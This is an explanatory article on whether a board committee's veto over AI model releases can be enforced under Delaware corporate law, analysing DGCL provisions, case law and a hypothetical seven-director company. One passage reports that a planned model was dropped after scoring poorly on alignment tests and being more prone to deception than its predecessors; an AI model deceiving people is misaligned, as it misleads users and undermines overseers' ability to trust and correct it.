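# Can a board committee's veto over AI releases be enforced under Delaware corporate law?

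## Who decides what in a Delaware corporation

Under a release veto, a company cannot make an AI model available until the veto's holder agrees. Some AI developers give this kind of power to a board committee, a group of one or more directors who exercise powers delegated by the full board. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, "along with the full board", can delay a launch over safety concerns. Critics ask what such a power is worth if the rest of the board wants to release the model. For a corporation formed in Delaware, the answer depends mostly on the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL), the statute that governs it wherever its offices are.

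The DGCL contains no rule about product releases. The State of Delaware's *About Delaware's General Corporation Law* explains that the statute covers only a corporation's internal affairs, meaning the relations between its owners and the people who run it, and leaves matters such as competition, labour and securities disclosure to other laws. A judge applying the DGCL to a disputed release would therefore focus on who in the company had the power to decide and whether they used it properly, and would spend little time on whether the model is dangerous.

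### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own the corporation's shares and elect its directors. Under section 141(k) of the DGCL, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove a director, with or without a reason. Stockholders can also change the bylaws, which are the corporation's internal rules. A few large decisions need both the board and the stockholders. To change the certificate of incorporation (the founding document filed with the state, usually called the charter), the board first adopts a resolution declaring the change advisable and then puts it to the stockholders, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Leaving Delaware works in much the same way. In a case before Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that hears corporate disputes without a jury, a board had recommended turning the company into a Nevada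 corporation, but the move still needed a majority of the outstanding shares. Stockholders who dislike a product launch can elect different directors, but by default they have no vote on the launch.

The directors decide almost everything else. The central provision is section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. Under it, the business and affairs of a corporation "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", except as "otherwise provided in this chapter or in its certificate of incorporation". "This chapter" means the DGCL. The words "under the direction of" let a board delegate the daily work. The exception covers the statute and the charter, but not bylaws, board resolutions or contracts. If a charter gives some of the board's powers to other people, they also take on the duties that go with those powers.

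The Delaware Supreme Court has called it a "cardinal precept" that directors, rather than shareholders, manage the corporation. Vice Chancellor Laster quoted that line near the start of *West Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024), a ruling on a founder's consent rights that the Supreme Court reversed in 2026. The text of section 141(a) has not changed in the meantime. The latest amendments to the DGCL, in force since 1 August 2026, change only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

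Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company from day to day. Their titles and duties come from the bylaws, or from a board resolution consistent with the bylaws. The board hires and fires the executive officers, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* notes.

Officers usually decide whether and when to release a product, and the board directs or oversees them. OpenAI (2025) described such an arrangement, in which an internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while directors oversee major releases. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than its predecessors. Her explanation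 does not establish which body within OpenAI made the decision, which is the key fact for assessing a veto.

A release veto works only by restricting others. It stops the officers from launching without the holder's consent and, if it is strong enough, stops the board as well. Restraining the officers is easy because the board already directs them and can instruct the chief executive not to ship anything the committee has refused. It is much harder to restrain the board, because the veto then limits the board's own power under section 141(a), and the directors who gave the instruction may later want to withdraw it. The DGCL has no rule made for this situation, so much of what a lawyer can offer is analysis drawn from cases about other kinds of corporate decisions.

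### The order of rank

How much a veto can restrain depends heavily on which document contains it. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann*, Vice Chancellor Laster (2015) ranked the DGCL first, then the charter, then the bylaws. A bylaw is void if it conflicts with the charter or the DGCL, and a charter provision is void if it conflicts with the DGCL. Board resolutions, the recorded decisions of the directors, rank below the bylaws.

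The higher the document, the more people it takes to change it.

| Document | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| DGCL | The Delaware legislature, by a supermajority |
| Charter | The board and the stockholders together: the board proposes, the stockholders approve |
| Bylaws | The stockholders, and also the directors if the charter gives them that power |
| Board resolution | The directors, normally by a simple majority of those at a meeting |

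Under section 109(a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, stockholders keep their full power to amend the bylaws even if the charter lets the directors amend them too. Both groups can therefore rewrite the same bylaw.

Contracts are separate from this hierarchy. A supply contract or loan agreement binds the corporation to another party, and if the board breaks it, the corporation can be sued. But the contract does not amend the charter or bylaws, even if the parties write that it should.

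*Sinchareonkul* concerned a chairman's tie-breaking vote that appeared in a company's bylaws but not in its charter. Semperit and Sri Trang were partners in the company, which sold latex gloves in the United States, and each chose four of its eight directors. Their 1998 contract gave the chairman, who came from Semperit's side, a second vote to break ties. The contract was to prevail over the charter in any conflict, and the partners were to amend the charter to match, but they never added the tie-breaking vote. In January 2015 the Semperit directors used that vote to raise a royalty payable to Semperit from $10 a year to 1.75% of net sales, which would be about $2.6 million on the 2013 sales of $150 million. A director from the other side sued, arguing that the bylaw was void.

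Section 141(d) of the DGCL allows a corporation's charter to give some directors more votes than others. Laster held that the claim was "colorable", meaning at least not frivolous, and sent it towards trial without deciding who was right. By then the Semperit directors had proposed a charter amendment to add the tie-breaking vote, which arguably should have been in the charter from the start. The partners had agreed on that vote in writing almost 17 years earlier, but it was still open to challenge because it was not in the charter. A release veto in the wrong document would run the same risk, though this is an inference from the case and not part of its holding.

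### Duties that apply whatever the documents allow

Delaware courts test corporate acts twice, a principle that Laster traced to a 1931 article by the corporate scholar Adolf Berle. A court first asks whether the act was legally permissible, which includes whether the power to do it was in the right document. It then asks whether the people in control acted equitably, roughly as a court examines how a trustee has used powers over other people's property.

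The second test rests on the fiduciary duties of loyalty and care that directors owe to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation's benefit and to keep their private interests out of the decision. Care requires them to inform themselves before deciding. Courts normally intervene over a lapse of care only if it amounts to gross negligence, which the State of Delaware describes as a drastic departure from the conduct expected of a careful fiduciary. A charter can also free directors from paying damages for a lapse of care, but not for disloyalty.

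Judges add a presumption in the directors' favour, called the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decide with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it later proves unwise. Directors can rely on the rule whether they release a model or hold it back after reading the safety evaluations. The rule will therefore often protect both sides of a split board, and a court will need something more to determine whose decision counts.

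Several AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit corporations whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Under section 365(b), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in striking this balance if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue over the balance. PBC status plausibly gives directors more room to delay a model's release for the public's sake, but it gives a committee no veto, because the duty to balance falls on the board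 as a whole.

### An example company

A hypothetical AI developer, incorporated in Delaware, has seven directors, three of whom form its safety committee. Of the 100 stockholder votes, the founders hold 40, outside investors 45 and employees 15. The company can also issue one special share to a trust. A special share, often called a golden share, is valuable for its governance rights, such as a right to consent to certain acts or to elect a director. This one carries no ordinary votes. A new model is due for release in ten days. The committee votes 3–0 against releasing it, but the other four directors want to go ahead.

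No group of stockholders has a majority alone, but any two groups do. Founders and investors together have 85 votes, investors and employees 60, founders and employees 55.

Under section 141(b), four of seven directors make a quorum, and a majority of those present carries a vote, unless the charter or the bylaws require more. At a full meeting, the four directors who favour shipping would therefore outvote the three committee members 4–3. The committee members cannot prevent this by staying away, since the four are a quorum without them. They can stop the board from acting without a meeting, because section 141(f) allows that only if every director consents in writing or electronically. The four will therefore have to meet, in person or by video, before the ten days run out. The effect of their vote on the committee's refusal depends on how the company created the committee's power.

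### Three meanings of "binding"

Whether the committee's veto is binding may mean any of three questions. A company can give a reassuring answer to one even when the answers to the other two are unfavorable.

*Was the veto validly created?* This depends on whether the company put the power in a document that can grant it, followed the steps for adopting that document, and avoided a conflict with any higher-ranking rule. The glove partners' tie-breaking vote had a problem of this kind, although both sides had once agreed to it.

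A valid veto may still be short-lived, depending on who can repeal it and by what vote. If four directors can repeal it, the committee's veto in the example lasts only until they can convene a meeting. If repeal also needs a stockholder vote, the four have ten days to win over at least two of the three groups, assuming that the vote requires a majority of all 100 votes. Both vetoes are valid on the day the committee refuses a release, and a public statement that "the committee can block a release" fits either of them.

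Under section 111 of the DGCL, the Court of Chancery can hear a suit to enforce a charter or a bylaw, but someone with the right to sue has to bring it. A director may be able to. In *Sinchareonkul*, the defendants argued that a director could not sue in his own name. Laster disagreed, reasoning that a director whose colleagues interfere with her rights as a director can go to court to protect them. But the suit might not be decided before a release. The director in that case wanted an injunction hearing within about three weeks. He had not shown a sufficient threat of irreparable harm, so he got a two-day trial in roughly 90 to 120 days. A judge might well treat an AI release as more urgent than that dispute, which concerned a royalty on gloves. On the same schedule, though, the safety committee's trial would take place about three months after the model was released.

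## A committee created by resolution or bylaw, and whether the board can overrule it

The quickest way to create a release veto is for the directors to pass a resolution. The resolution can form a safety committee, as OpenAI's board did in 2024, and give that committee power over releases. This requires no stockholder approval or state filing. But the directors can usually abolish the committee by resolution too. Creating the committee in a bylaw may slow them down, depending on who can amend the bylaws.

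### What a board can delegate

Subsection (c)(2) of the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* lets a board form committees of one or more directors. The subsection applies to corporations formed on or after 1 July 1996 and to older ones that opt in.

Only directors can be members of the committee, so a company cannot give an outside safety researcher a vote on it. Potter Anderson's *Obeid v. Hogan* summarises a 2016 case in which two managers chose a retired federal judge, who was not a director, as the only member of a committee. They wanted the committee to take control of claims that a third manager had brought against them on behalf of two related companies. Vice Chancellor Laster held that the retired judge could not serve, because giving a board's authority over the claims to a non-director would "risk an improper abdication of authority". Both companies were limited liability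 companies rather than corporations, but one had copied the corporate rules on boards and committees, so Laster applied corporate principles to it.

The committee can still consult outside experts. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report, if the company chose the expert with reasonable care. Three directors with no technical training could therefore base a refusal on an evaluator's findings, as long as the decision was their own.

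A committee can have all the board's powers over the business, with two exceptions. It cannot approve, or recommend to the stockholders, anything (other than the election or removal of directors) that the DGCL expressly requires stockholders to vote on, such as a charter amendment. It also cannot adopt, amend or repeal a bylaw. Releasing a model falls under neither exception, so a board can let a committee decide on releases, and the power to decide includes the power to refuse. No court has ruled on a committee's veto over an AI model, but this conclusion follows from the statute's text. Because a safety committee cannot change the bylaws, it depends on others to protect its veto by writing it into them.

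A committee has these powers only "to the extent provided" in a board resolution or in the bylaws, so its authority depends on how its mandate is worded. In *Perlegos v. Atmel Corporation* (Noble, 2007), the board of Atmel, a chip maker, had given five directors its "full power and authority" to take any action they thought appropriate over travel expenses. Thirteen days later they dismissed two of the company's founders, one of them the chief executive, for taking personal trips at the company's expense. The founders argued that the resolution did not empower the committee to dismiss anyone, but Vice Chancellor Noble let the dismissals stand. A safety committee with a mandate to "review" releases and "make recommendations" would have no comparable power.

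Suppose the example company has a strong resolution that forbids the officers to make a new model available to anyone outside the company until the safety committee approves. Under section 141(c)(4), two of the three members are a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so the 3–0 refusal is a valid committee decision. A careful drafter would also rule out subcommittees, because section 141(c)(3) otherwise lets the committee delegate its power to a subcommittee of as few as one director.

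### Taking the power back

A board that delegates a decision can normally take it back. In the Atmel case, Noble wrote that the power to take an action includes the power to undo it, as long as nothing restricts that power and those who use it respect their fiduciary duties. He quoted an earlier Delaware ruling, *Unisuper v. News Corporation*, in which the court called it an elementary principle that a board able to adopt resolutions or policies can also rescind them.

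The dispute behind this rule began when George Perlegos, the dismissed chief executive, used his remaining post as chairman to call a stockholder meeting to remove the five directors who had dismissed him. The next day the board elected a new chairman, who cancelled the meeting on its instructions. Noble held that the new chairman had the power to cancel, but that he and the board lacked a good enough reason, and ordered Atmel to hold the meeting. Directors who withdraw a safety committee's mandate could also be asked whether they had the power to do so and whether their reason was good enough. They would probably have an easier time justifying their reason, because withdrawing a mandate takes no vote away from stockholders. The Atmel directors had stopped stockholders from voting on the directors' own seats, a vote that Delaware courts guard closely.

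In the example company, the four directors who want to ship must first call a board meeting and notify all seven directors. Atmel's bylaws required at least 24 hours' notice by telephone or electronic means. An e-mail sent about 40 hours ahead was enough, even though one director testified that he was travelling and never read it. If the notice had been improper, the committee formed at that meeting would not have validly existed and its acts would have been void. A release decision made at a hastily called meeting without proper notice could be void in the same way. Under a bylaw like Atmel's, the four could lawfully meet the day after the committee's refusal, with nine days to spare.

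At a meeting of all seven directors, the board votes 4–3 to dissolve the committee, with the committee's three members voting against. It then votes, by the same margin, to instruct the chief executive to release the model. The four in the majority could instead keep the committee but limit it to giving advice, or replace its members with directors who will approve the release. If they replaced the members, the company could go on telling the public that no model ships without the safety committee's approval.

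If the three committee members stay away, three votes are enough. The older rule in section 141(c)(1) required a majority of the whole board to form a committee, but section 141(c)(2) does not.

The order of the two motions may matter. If the board approves the release while the committee's mandate is still in force, the committee can argue that the board no longer had the power to make that decision. The cases on litigation committees, discussed below, give this argument some support. The board can avoid the problem by revoking the mandate first.

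### A resolution that calls itself irrevocable

Suppose the directors had written into the resolution that no later board could withdraw the committee's power. The leading authority on such promises is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Quickturn Design Systems, Inc. v. Shapiro* (1998), which arose from a hostile takeover.

In August 1998 Mentor Graphics offered $12.125 a share for Quickturn, a maker of chip-design tools, and set out to replace its board. Quickturn had a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes a hostile purchase prohibitively expensive unless the target's directors cancel ("redeem") the plan. Mentor's nominees could have redeemed it once elected, so Quickturn's directors changed the plan to bar a newly elected board from redeeming it for six months if doing so would help a bidder who had backed the board's election.

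The court struck down the change. It held that under section 141(a) any limit on the board's authority must appear in the charter, and Quickturn's charter contained none. The provision was invalid even though it covered a single subject for six months, because it restricted the new directors in "an area of fundamental importance to the shareholders", negotiating a sale of the company. The court also relied on fiduciary duties, because the provision would have prevented a new board from redeeming the plan even if it concluded that the stockholders' interests required it to.

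An irrevocable safety resolution would probably fail for the same reason, although its defenders could point to two differences. First, the four directors in the example are not newly elected and may even have voted to create the committee, so holding them to their promise would not frustrate an election. But limits on the board's power belong in the charter whether or not there has been an election, and a sitting board can ordinarily rescind its own resolutions. An irrevocable resolution would also bind whichever directors the stockholders elected next, which is very close to what happened in *Quickturn*.

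The subject also differs, since a product launch usually matters less to stockholders than a sale of the company. A court might tolerate a small restriction on routine business, but a power to block every release is more than that for an AI developer whose revenue depends on its newest model. This is an argument by analogy, because the court was dealing with a takeover defence.

A resolution might instead say that changing it requires the votes of at least six of the seven directors, but the text of the DGCL is a problem for that too. Section 141(b) lets the charter or bylaws require more than a majority vote of the board, but does not mention board resolutions. Section 141(c)(4), which covers votes within a committee, does mention them, so a board resolution can require unanimity among the safety committee's members. The contrast suggests that the legislature left resolutions out of section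 141(b) on purpose. On this reading, four directors can repeal the six-vote requirement and dissolve the committee at the same meeting.

### Cases in which a board could not simply take over

Delaware courts have nonetheless sometimes refused to let a board act on a matter it had given to a committee. The best-known examples concern lawsuits in which most of the directors, or the people who had appointed them, had something to lose.

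This line of cases starts with the Delaware Supreme Court's *Zapata Corp. v. Maldonado* (1981). William Maldonado, a stockholder, had sued ten of Zapata's directors and officers on the corporation's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit. Every director was a defendant. By 1979 four of them had left the board, and the rest appointed two new outside directors and made them a committee to decide whether the litigation should continue. The board declared in advance that the committee's decision would be "final", binding on the corporation and not open to review by the board. The committee decided that the company should seek to end the suits.

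The Supreme Court traced the board's power over litigation to section 141(a) and accepted that a board could use such a committee to seek dismissal of a suit. Because of the risk of abuse, it set a two-part test. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board Committee’s Motion* explains that a judge first checks the committee's independence and good faith and the reasonableness of its investigation. The judge then applies independent business judgment to decide whether the suit should end.

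Zapata's directors had called the committee's decision final, but they never tried to reverse it, so the case does not settle whether they could have. They delegated the decision because they could not credibly make it themselves. In *Kaufman v. Beal* (1983), as quoted in a Weinberg Center slide presentation (2024), the Court of Chancery said that a board could form a litigation committee because the board was "under a disability" as to the claims. Directors who honestly disagree about a model's safety do not have that disability.

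*Rowan v. Infinity Q Capital Management* (2022) comes closer to a dispute over who may act. Morris James' *Board Lacks Standing to Bring Motion to Dismiss* describes a board that gave a committee all its authority over certain derivative claims. The committee's only member was a newly appointed director, and the complaint alleged that the other directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. The board had formed the committee before the plaintiff sued, and not in response to a demand or litigation, but then itself moved to dismiss the suit on procedural grounds. The court denied the motion, finding that the board had delegated that authority and no longer had standing to make it.

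The outcome in *Rowan* depended on the terms and timing of the delegation and on the alleged conflicts. A safety committee could cite *Rowan* against a board that approved a release while the committee's exclusive mandate was still in force. But the *Rowan* board had tried to act alongside its committee, whereas the four directors in the example would dissolve theirs first.

The closest case to an actual reversal is *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020). In October 2019, after WeWork's IPO failed, SoftBank agreed to invest in the company and to buy up to $3 billion of shares from other stockholders. A special committee of two directors had negotiated the deal. In April 2020, SoftBank, by then WeWork's controlling stockholder, called off the share purchase, arguing that several conditions had not been met. The committee sued SoftBank in WeWork's name.

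SoftBank asked WeWork to withdraw the suit. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Board Committees And Litigation Among Conflicted Parties* (2021), the board then hired a search firm, appointed two directors for two months, and asked them whether the special committee had ever had authority to sue. They reported that it had not, and WeWork asked the court to dismiss its own complaint.

Chancellor Bouchard refused to end the suit against SoftBank. The question was new in Delaware, according to Shearman & Sterling, and he answered it with a test modelled on *Zapata*. He found that the temporary directors were independent, but that they had not looked into the merits of the claim and had misread a resolution that gave the special committee all the board's powers in connection with a potential transaction. He also found that ending the suit would be "fundamentally unfair" because the stockholders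 who had offered their shares were not parties to the contract and could not sue under it.

*WeWork* shows that a committee's authority can survive a board's attempt to undo its work. However, the court applied the strict test because most of the directors were appointees of SoftBank, the defendant. Hughes Hubbard & Reed infer from the opinion that, without that conflict, the court would generally have deferred to the board's business judgment. They also read it as suggesting that a board that distrusts its committee would do better to hand the lawsuit to a second committee of permanent directors.

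In an honest dispute over safety, then, *WeWork* helps the four directors more than the committee. If they have no personal interest in the launch and have read the evaluations, a court would probably treat their withdrawal of the committee's mandate as an ordinary business decision. The committee could ask for the stricter test if, for instance, each of the four stood to collect a large bonus when the model shipped, or if they owed their seats to an investor with a side contract that depended on the launch.

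Even so, it would be asking a court to extend that test beyond lawsuits. WeWork needed a judge's permission to drop a pending suit, so the judge had to examine the board's reasons. A company can release a model without a judge's permission, so a court would review that decision only if someone sued.

### Section 144 and the power to reject

Under the 2025 text of section 144(b) of the DGCL, a deal with a controlling stockholder can gain protection from fiduciary claims if a committee with the power to reject the deal approves it or recommends it for approval. The board must have expressly given the committee that power, along with the power to negotiate the deal or oversee its negotiation. The committee needs at least two directors, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested in the deal. They must know the material facts, and a majority of the disinterested members must approve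 in good faith and without gross negligence.

This does not help a safety committee in an ordinary release dispute, because making a model available to customers is not a deal between the corporation and its controlling stockholder. The section might matter if the release were part of such a deal, such as an exclusive licence to the controlling stockholder's own company, but its protection would then concern the licence's fairness, not the model's safety.

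Even where it applies, section 144 does not prohibit a deal because a committee rejected it. Most controlling-stockholder transactions can get the same protection that committee approval provides if their terms are fair. They can also get it through an informed, uncoerced vote of the disinterested stockholders, if the deal is conditioned on that vote when it is submitted to them. Committee approval provides this protection only if the committee has the power to reject the deal. Nothing in these provisions stops a board from taking that power away, though the board then cannot rely on the committee's approval for protection.

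### Moving the veto into the bylaws

If the bylaws create the safety committee, the four directors cannot dissolve it by resolution, because a bylaw outranks a resolution. They would have to change the bylaw first.

The four directors may not need to dissolve the committee, however. If the bylaw requires a committee of three directors but leaves the appointments to the board, the four can replace all three members without changing the bylaw. The bylaw therefore needs to protect the members' seats as well as the committee, perhaps by requiring six of the seven directors to approve the removal of a committee member.

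A simpler design replaces the committee's veto with a bylaw that raises the number of board votes needed for a release, as section 141(b) allows. If a release needs six votes out of seven, any two directors can block it, and the motion in the example fails with four votes for and three against. A five-vote requirement would also stop it, but only if all three committee members voted against it.

The bylaw must also forbid the officers to release a model without a board vote. Otherwise the chief executive could release it under existing authority even if the directors failed to reach six votes. The design would also let any two directors block a launch for reasons unrelated to safety, such as to gain leverage in a dispute over pay or strategy.

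A bylaw that forbids a release unless the committee consents has a less certain legal basis. Under section 141(c)(2), a bylaw can set out a committee's powers. Using that bylaw to exclude the rest of the board from the decision goes further, and *Quickturn* requires any limits on the board's authority to be in the charter. A defender of the bylaw could reply that section 141(a) also makes an exception for what the DGCL itself provides, and that section 141(c)(2) is part of the DGCL. No court has settled this for a release veto.

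### How tightly a bylaw can bind directors

The main authority on the limits of such bylaws is *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME Employees Pension Plan*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 2008. A union pension fund that held shares in CA, a software company, proposed a bylaw requiring the company to reimburse stockholders for running candidates for its board. CA would have to cover a stockholder's reasonable expenses if the stockholder ran candidates for a minority of the seats and at least one of them won. The Securities and Exchange Commission asked the court whether stockholders could properly vote on the bylaw, and whether it would break Delaware law.

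The court answered yes to both questions. Stockholders may adopt bylaws that govern how a board makes decisions, but not bylaws that dictate particular business decisions, and the court considered this proposal sufficiently concerned with process. But the proposal was unlawful as written, because it would have forced the directors to pay even where their fiduciary duties required them to refuse.

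A six-vote requirement for releases fits well with this ruling. It concerns how the board decides, section 141(b) permits it, and every director remains free to vote on their own judgment. A bylaw that banned all models above some level of capability would be much harder to defend, because it would dictate the business decision. The committee-consent bylaw falls in between, because it regulates who decides but could also prevent most directors from acting when they believe their duties require it.

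That could happen for reasons of safety as well as profit. Suppose the new model fixes a dangerous fault in the one customers already use. The committee refuses to release the new model because of a different risk, but the other four directors conclude that leaving the old one in service is worse. A bylaw that left them no way to act would be open to the same objection that defeated the pension fund's proposal.

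A drafter could add an exception for when the board concludes, on legal advice, that its fiduciary duties require a release. That would make the bylaw easier to defend in court, but the four directors who want to release would decide whether the exception applied, so they could evade the bylaw more easily.

### Who can repeal the bylaw

Even a valid bylaw protects the veto only until someone repeals it, and the directors can do that quickly if the charter gives them power over the bylaws. On 21 August 1998, Quickturn's directors changed both the rights plan and a bylaw at one meeting. The bylaw had let holders of 10% of the shares call a stockholder meeting at any time. The amendment delayed any such meeting until 90 to 100 days after the company had validated the request. The Court of Chancery upheld the amendment, and Mentor did not appeal that part of the ruling. If the example company's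 directors have the same power, the four can repeal a safety bylaw at a single meeting and then approve the release.

The bylaw can require six directors' votes to repeal it, which gives it some protection. Section 141(b) appears to allow this, because amending a bylaw is also an act of the board. But if the charter lets a simple majority of directors amend the bylaws, the charter would override the six-vote requirement. The table applies if the charter has no such rule and all the directors and stockholders vote.

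| Position in the example company | Who can repeal the safety bylaw |
|---|---|
| Directors can amend bylaws; the safety bylaw has no special rule for its repeal | Four of seven directors, or stockholders with a majority of the 100 votes |
| Directors can amend bylaws; the safety bylaw requires six of them for its repeal | Six of seven directors, or stockholders with a majority of the 100 votes |
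| The charter gives directors no power to amend bylaws | Stockholders with a majority of the 100 votes |

Stockholders might also adopt a bylaw that prohibits directors from ever repealing it. It is unclear whether such a prohibition is valid when the charter gives directors a general power to amend bylaws. The Court of Chancery noted this uncertainty in *General DataComm Industries v. State of Wisconsin Investment Board* (1999) but did not resolve it.

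None of these devices stops the stockholders from repealing the bylaw. In the example, the founders and employees together have 55 votes, enough to repeal it even if the investors and all seven directors object. A stockholder meeting needs at least ten days' notice under section 222 of the DGCL, which would use up all the time before the planned release. But section 228 lets stockholders act by written consent without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. The founders and employees could sign the repeal within a day, if enough employees agreed. Once the bylaw is repealed, the four directors can approve the release by an ordinary majority.

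Courts set one limit on this power. In *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004), the company's controlling stockholder, the newspaper owner Conrad Black, had agreed to support a board-led review of the company's future, then secretly arranged to sell his controlling stake. The board formed a committee of directors to respond. Black used his voting power to adopt bylaws that abolished the committee and required every director to agree to important board decisions. The Court of Chancery held that the DGCL permitted such bylaws, but struck them down because Black had adopted them to escape his obligations. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2005, agreeing, as Noble later noted, that the bylaws were invalid in equity because of their "inequitable purpose".

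A safety committee could cite *Hollinger* to challenge the repeal of its bylaw if the founders repealed it to protect a private deal of their own. The case would help much less if the founders and employees repealed it simply because they thought the committee was wrong about the model. Stockholders are generally free to vote in their own interest, and wanting the company to sell its product is not by itself an inequitable purpose.

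## Writing the veto into the certificate of incorporation

A charter clause is harder to repeal than a bylaw, because both the board and the stockholders must approve an amendment. In the example company, neither the founders and employees nor the four directors who want to ship could repeal it on their own. *Quickturn* also requires limits on a board's authority to be in the charter, so a veto written there avoids the main objection to an irrevocable resolution.

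Two sections of the DGCL let a company write the veto into its charter. Section 141(a) makes the board's control of the company subject to the charter. If the charter provides for someone else to manage some part of the business, the board's powers and duties there "shall be exercised or performed to such extent and by such person or persons" as the charter states. Section 102(b)(1) allows provisions "defining, limiting and regulating the powers of the corporation, the directors, and the stockholders", as long as they are "not contrary to the laws of this State". A company can therefore use its charter to give the release decision to a smaller group, or to set a condition for releases that the board cannot waive.

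Laster struck down a founder's contractual vetoes in *Moelis*, a ruling that has since been reversed, but he wrote that the founder could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter.

### How far a charter can limit the board

A charter can take away a power that the DGCL gives to directors without being "contrary to the laws of this State." Vice Chancellor Strine (2004) reached this conclusion in *Jones Apparel Group, Inc., and MSC Acquisition Corp., v. Maxwell Shoe Company*, where the directors of Maxwell Shoe, a footwear company, had argued the opposite about their own charter.

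Jones Apparel, a clothing company, had offered $20 a share for Maxwell. Maxwell's board called the price inadequate, so Jones set out to remove the directors by collecting written consents from stockholders. Only those who own shares on a "record date" can take part. Maxwell's charter fixed that date as the day on which the first signed consent reached the company, but the directors chose 25 March 2004, before any consent had arrived. They relied on section 213(b), which lets a board set the record date. They also pointed out that, unlike dozens of other provisions in the DGCL, section 213(b) does not expressly allow a charter to vary its rule.

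Strine held that the charter clause was valid, which made the record date 21 April. He reasoned that section 102(b)(1) would add nothing to the statute if a charter could change only the rules that expressly allow it. He adapted a test from a 1952 Delaware Supreme Court case, under which a court strikes down a charter clause only if it violates a mandatory rule of the statute or of judge-made law. Before this ruling, according to FindLaw's *Jones Apparel*, lawyers had typically advised clients to limit a board's statutory power only where the relevant section expressly provided for it. In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), the Delaware Supreme Court drew on the same 1952 case and wrote that section 102(b)(1) bars only clauses that would "achieve a result forbidden by settled rules of public policy".

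Strine's opinion notes that the Court of Chancery had upheld a charter clause requiring a 75% stockholder vote before the company could issue shares. The court had struck down a clause that let only holders of 25% of the stock inspect the company's books, and another that abolished annual meetings and gave all the directors three-year terms at once. Strine left open whether a charter could take away the board's power to approve a merger or a charter amendment. He wrote that such restrictions would be "far more serious intrusions on core director duties" than a rule about record dates.

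No court has decided whether a charter can give a board committee a veto over releases, but it probably can. No section of the DGCL gives the board a specific power over product releases, so the veto limits only the board's general power to manage the company under section 141(a), and that section expressly allows the charter to provide otherwise. The best argument against the veto is that whoever controls an AI developer's releases controls much of the company. But section 141(a) allows people other than the board to do some of the managing.

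The same cases show what a drafter should leave out. Permanent seats for safety directors would conflict with the rules on directors' terms, and a veto over mergers or charter amendments would raise the questions that Strine left open. Barring the committee's opponents from inspecting records or suing would be even riskier, because Delaware courts treat stockholders' ability to monitor directors as fundamental.

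A charter clause also cannot undo every consequence of a forbidden release. Section 124 of the DGCL protects some completed transactions from the argument that the corporation lacked the power to make them, as Morris James noted in summarising a 2012 case. If the example company sold licences to its new model in breach of the charter, the customers could probably keep them under section 124. The charter also would not bind a stranger who had downloaded the model.

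### A committee that the board cannot dissolve

The most direct design is a clause that creates the safety committee and gives it sole authority to approve releases. The committee's legal basis would be section 141(a), as a group of "persons" to whom the charter has given one of the board's powers. It would not be section 141(c)(2), which does not mention the charter as a source of a committee's powers.

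In the example, the committee's 3–0 refusal would then settle the matter within the company. The four other directors could still meet and vote 4–3 to release the model, but the vote would have no effect because the full board would no longer have that power. They could not dissolve the committee by resolution or bylaw, since both rank below the charter. Without the word "sole", the four could argue that the committee and the board each had authority to approve a release.

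The closest detailed model is a charter clause for lawsuits, which Robert Greco proposed in *A Corporate Governance Solution to the Inefficiencies of Entire Fairness* (*The Business Lawyer*, Fall 2024). The clause would give independent directors exclusive power over derivative claims, which stockholders bring on the corporation's behalf. A stockholder must normally ask the board to sue before bringing such a claim, but can skip this step by showing that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. This is easier to show when the board includes executives or a controlling stockholder's appointees. Greco argued that if the charter gives the decision to independent directors alone, a court should examine only those directors' impartiality.

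Greco based the clause on section 141(a), or alternatively on the weighted votes that section 141(d) allows. He also argued that it fits Delaware's public policy, because the courts have long preferred that independent directors control a company's litigation.

The statutory part of this argument also applies to a safety committee, but only some of the policy reasoning does, because Delaware courts have no comparable tradition of preferring safety committees to full boards on product decisions. Under the test in *Jones Apparel*, though, the committee does not need a policy in its favour as long as no mandatory rule is against it.

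No court appears to have ruled on a clause like Greco's. Greco was responding to a 2024 ruling that a deal with a controlling stockholder escapes close judicial review only if both a committee and a vote of the other stockholders approve it. Since the 2025 change to section 144, either approval is enough for most such deals, so companies may have less reason to try such a clause.

### Votes that outweigh the rest of the board

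A charter can leave release decisions with the board but give some directors more votes on them. Section 141(d) refers to unequal votes "on any matter", and Greco reads this as allowing a charter to weight directors' votes differently for a specified subject. The three safety directors could therefore have extra votes on releases and one vote each on everything else.

The number of extra votes determines whether the committee has to be unanimous to block a release. In the table, all seven directors attend, and the four directors outside the committee have one vote each and support the release.

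| Votes per committee member | Votes needed to approve | All three members oppose | Two oppose, one supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 7 | Passes 4–3 | Passes 5–2 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | Fails 4–6 | Passes 6–4 |
| 3 | 7 of 13 | Fails 4–9 | Passes 7–6 |
| 4 | 9 of 16 | Fails 4–12 | Fails 8–8 |
| 5 | 10 of 19 | Fails 4–15 | Fails 9–10 |

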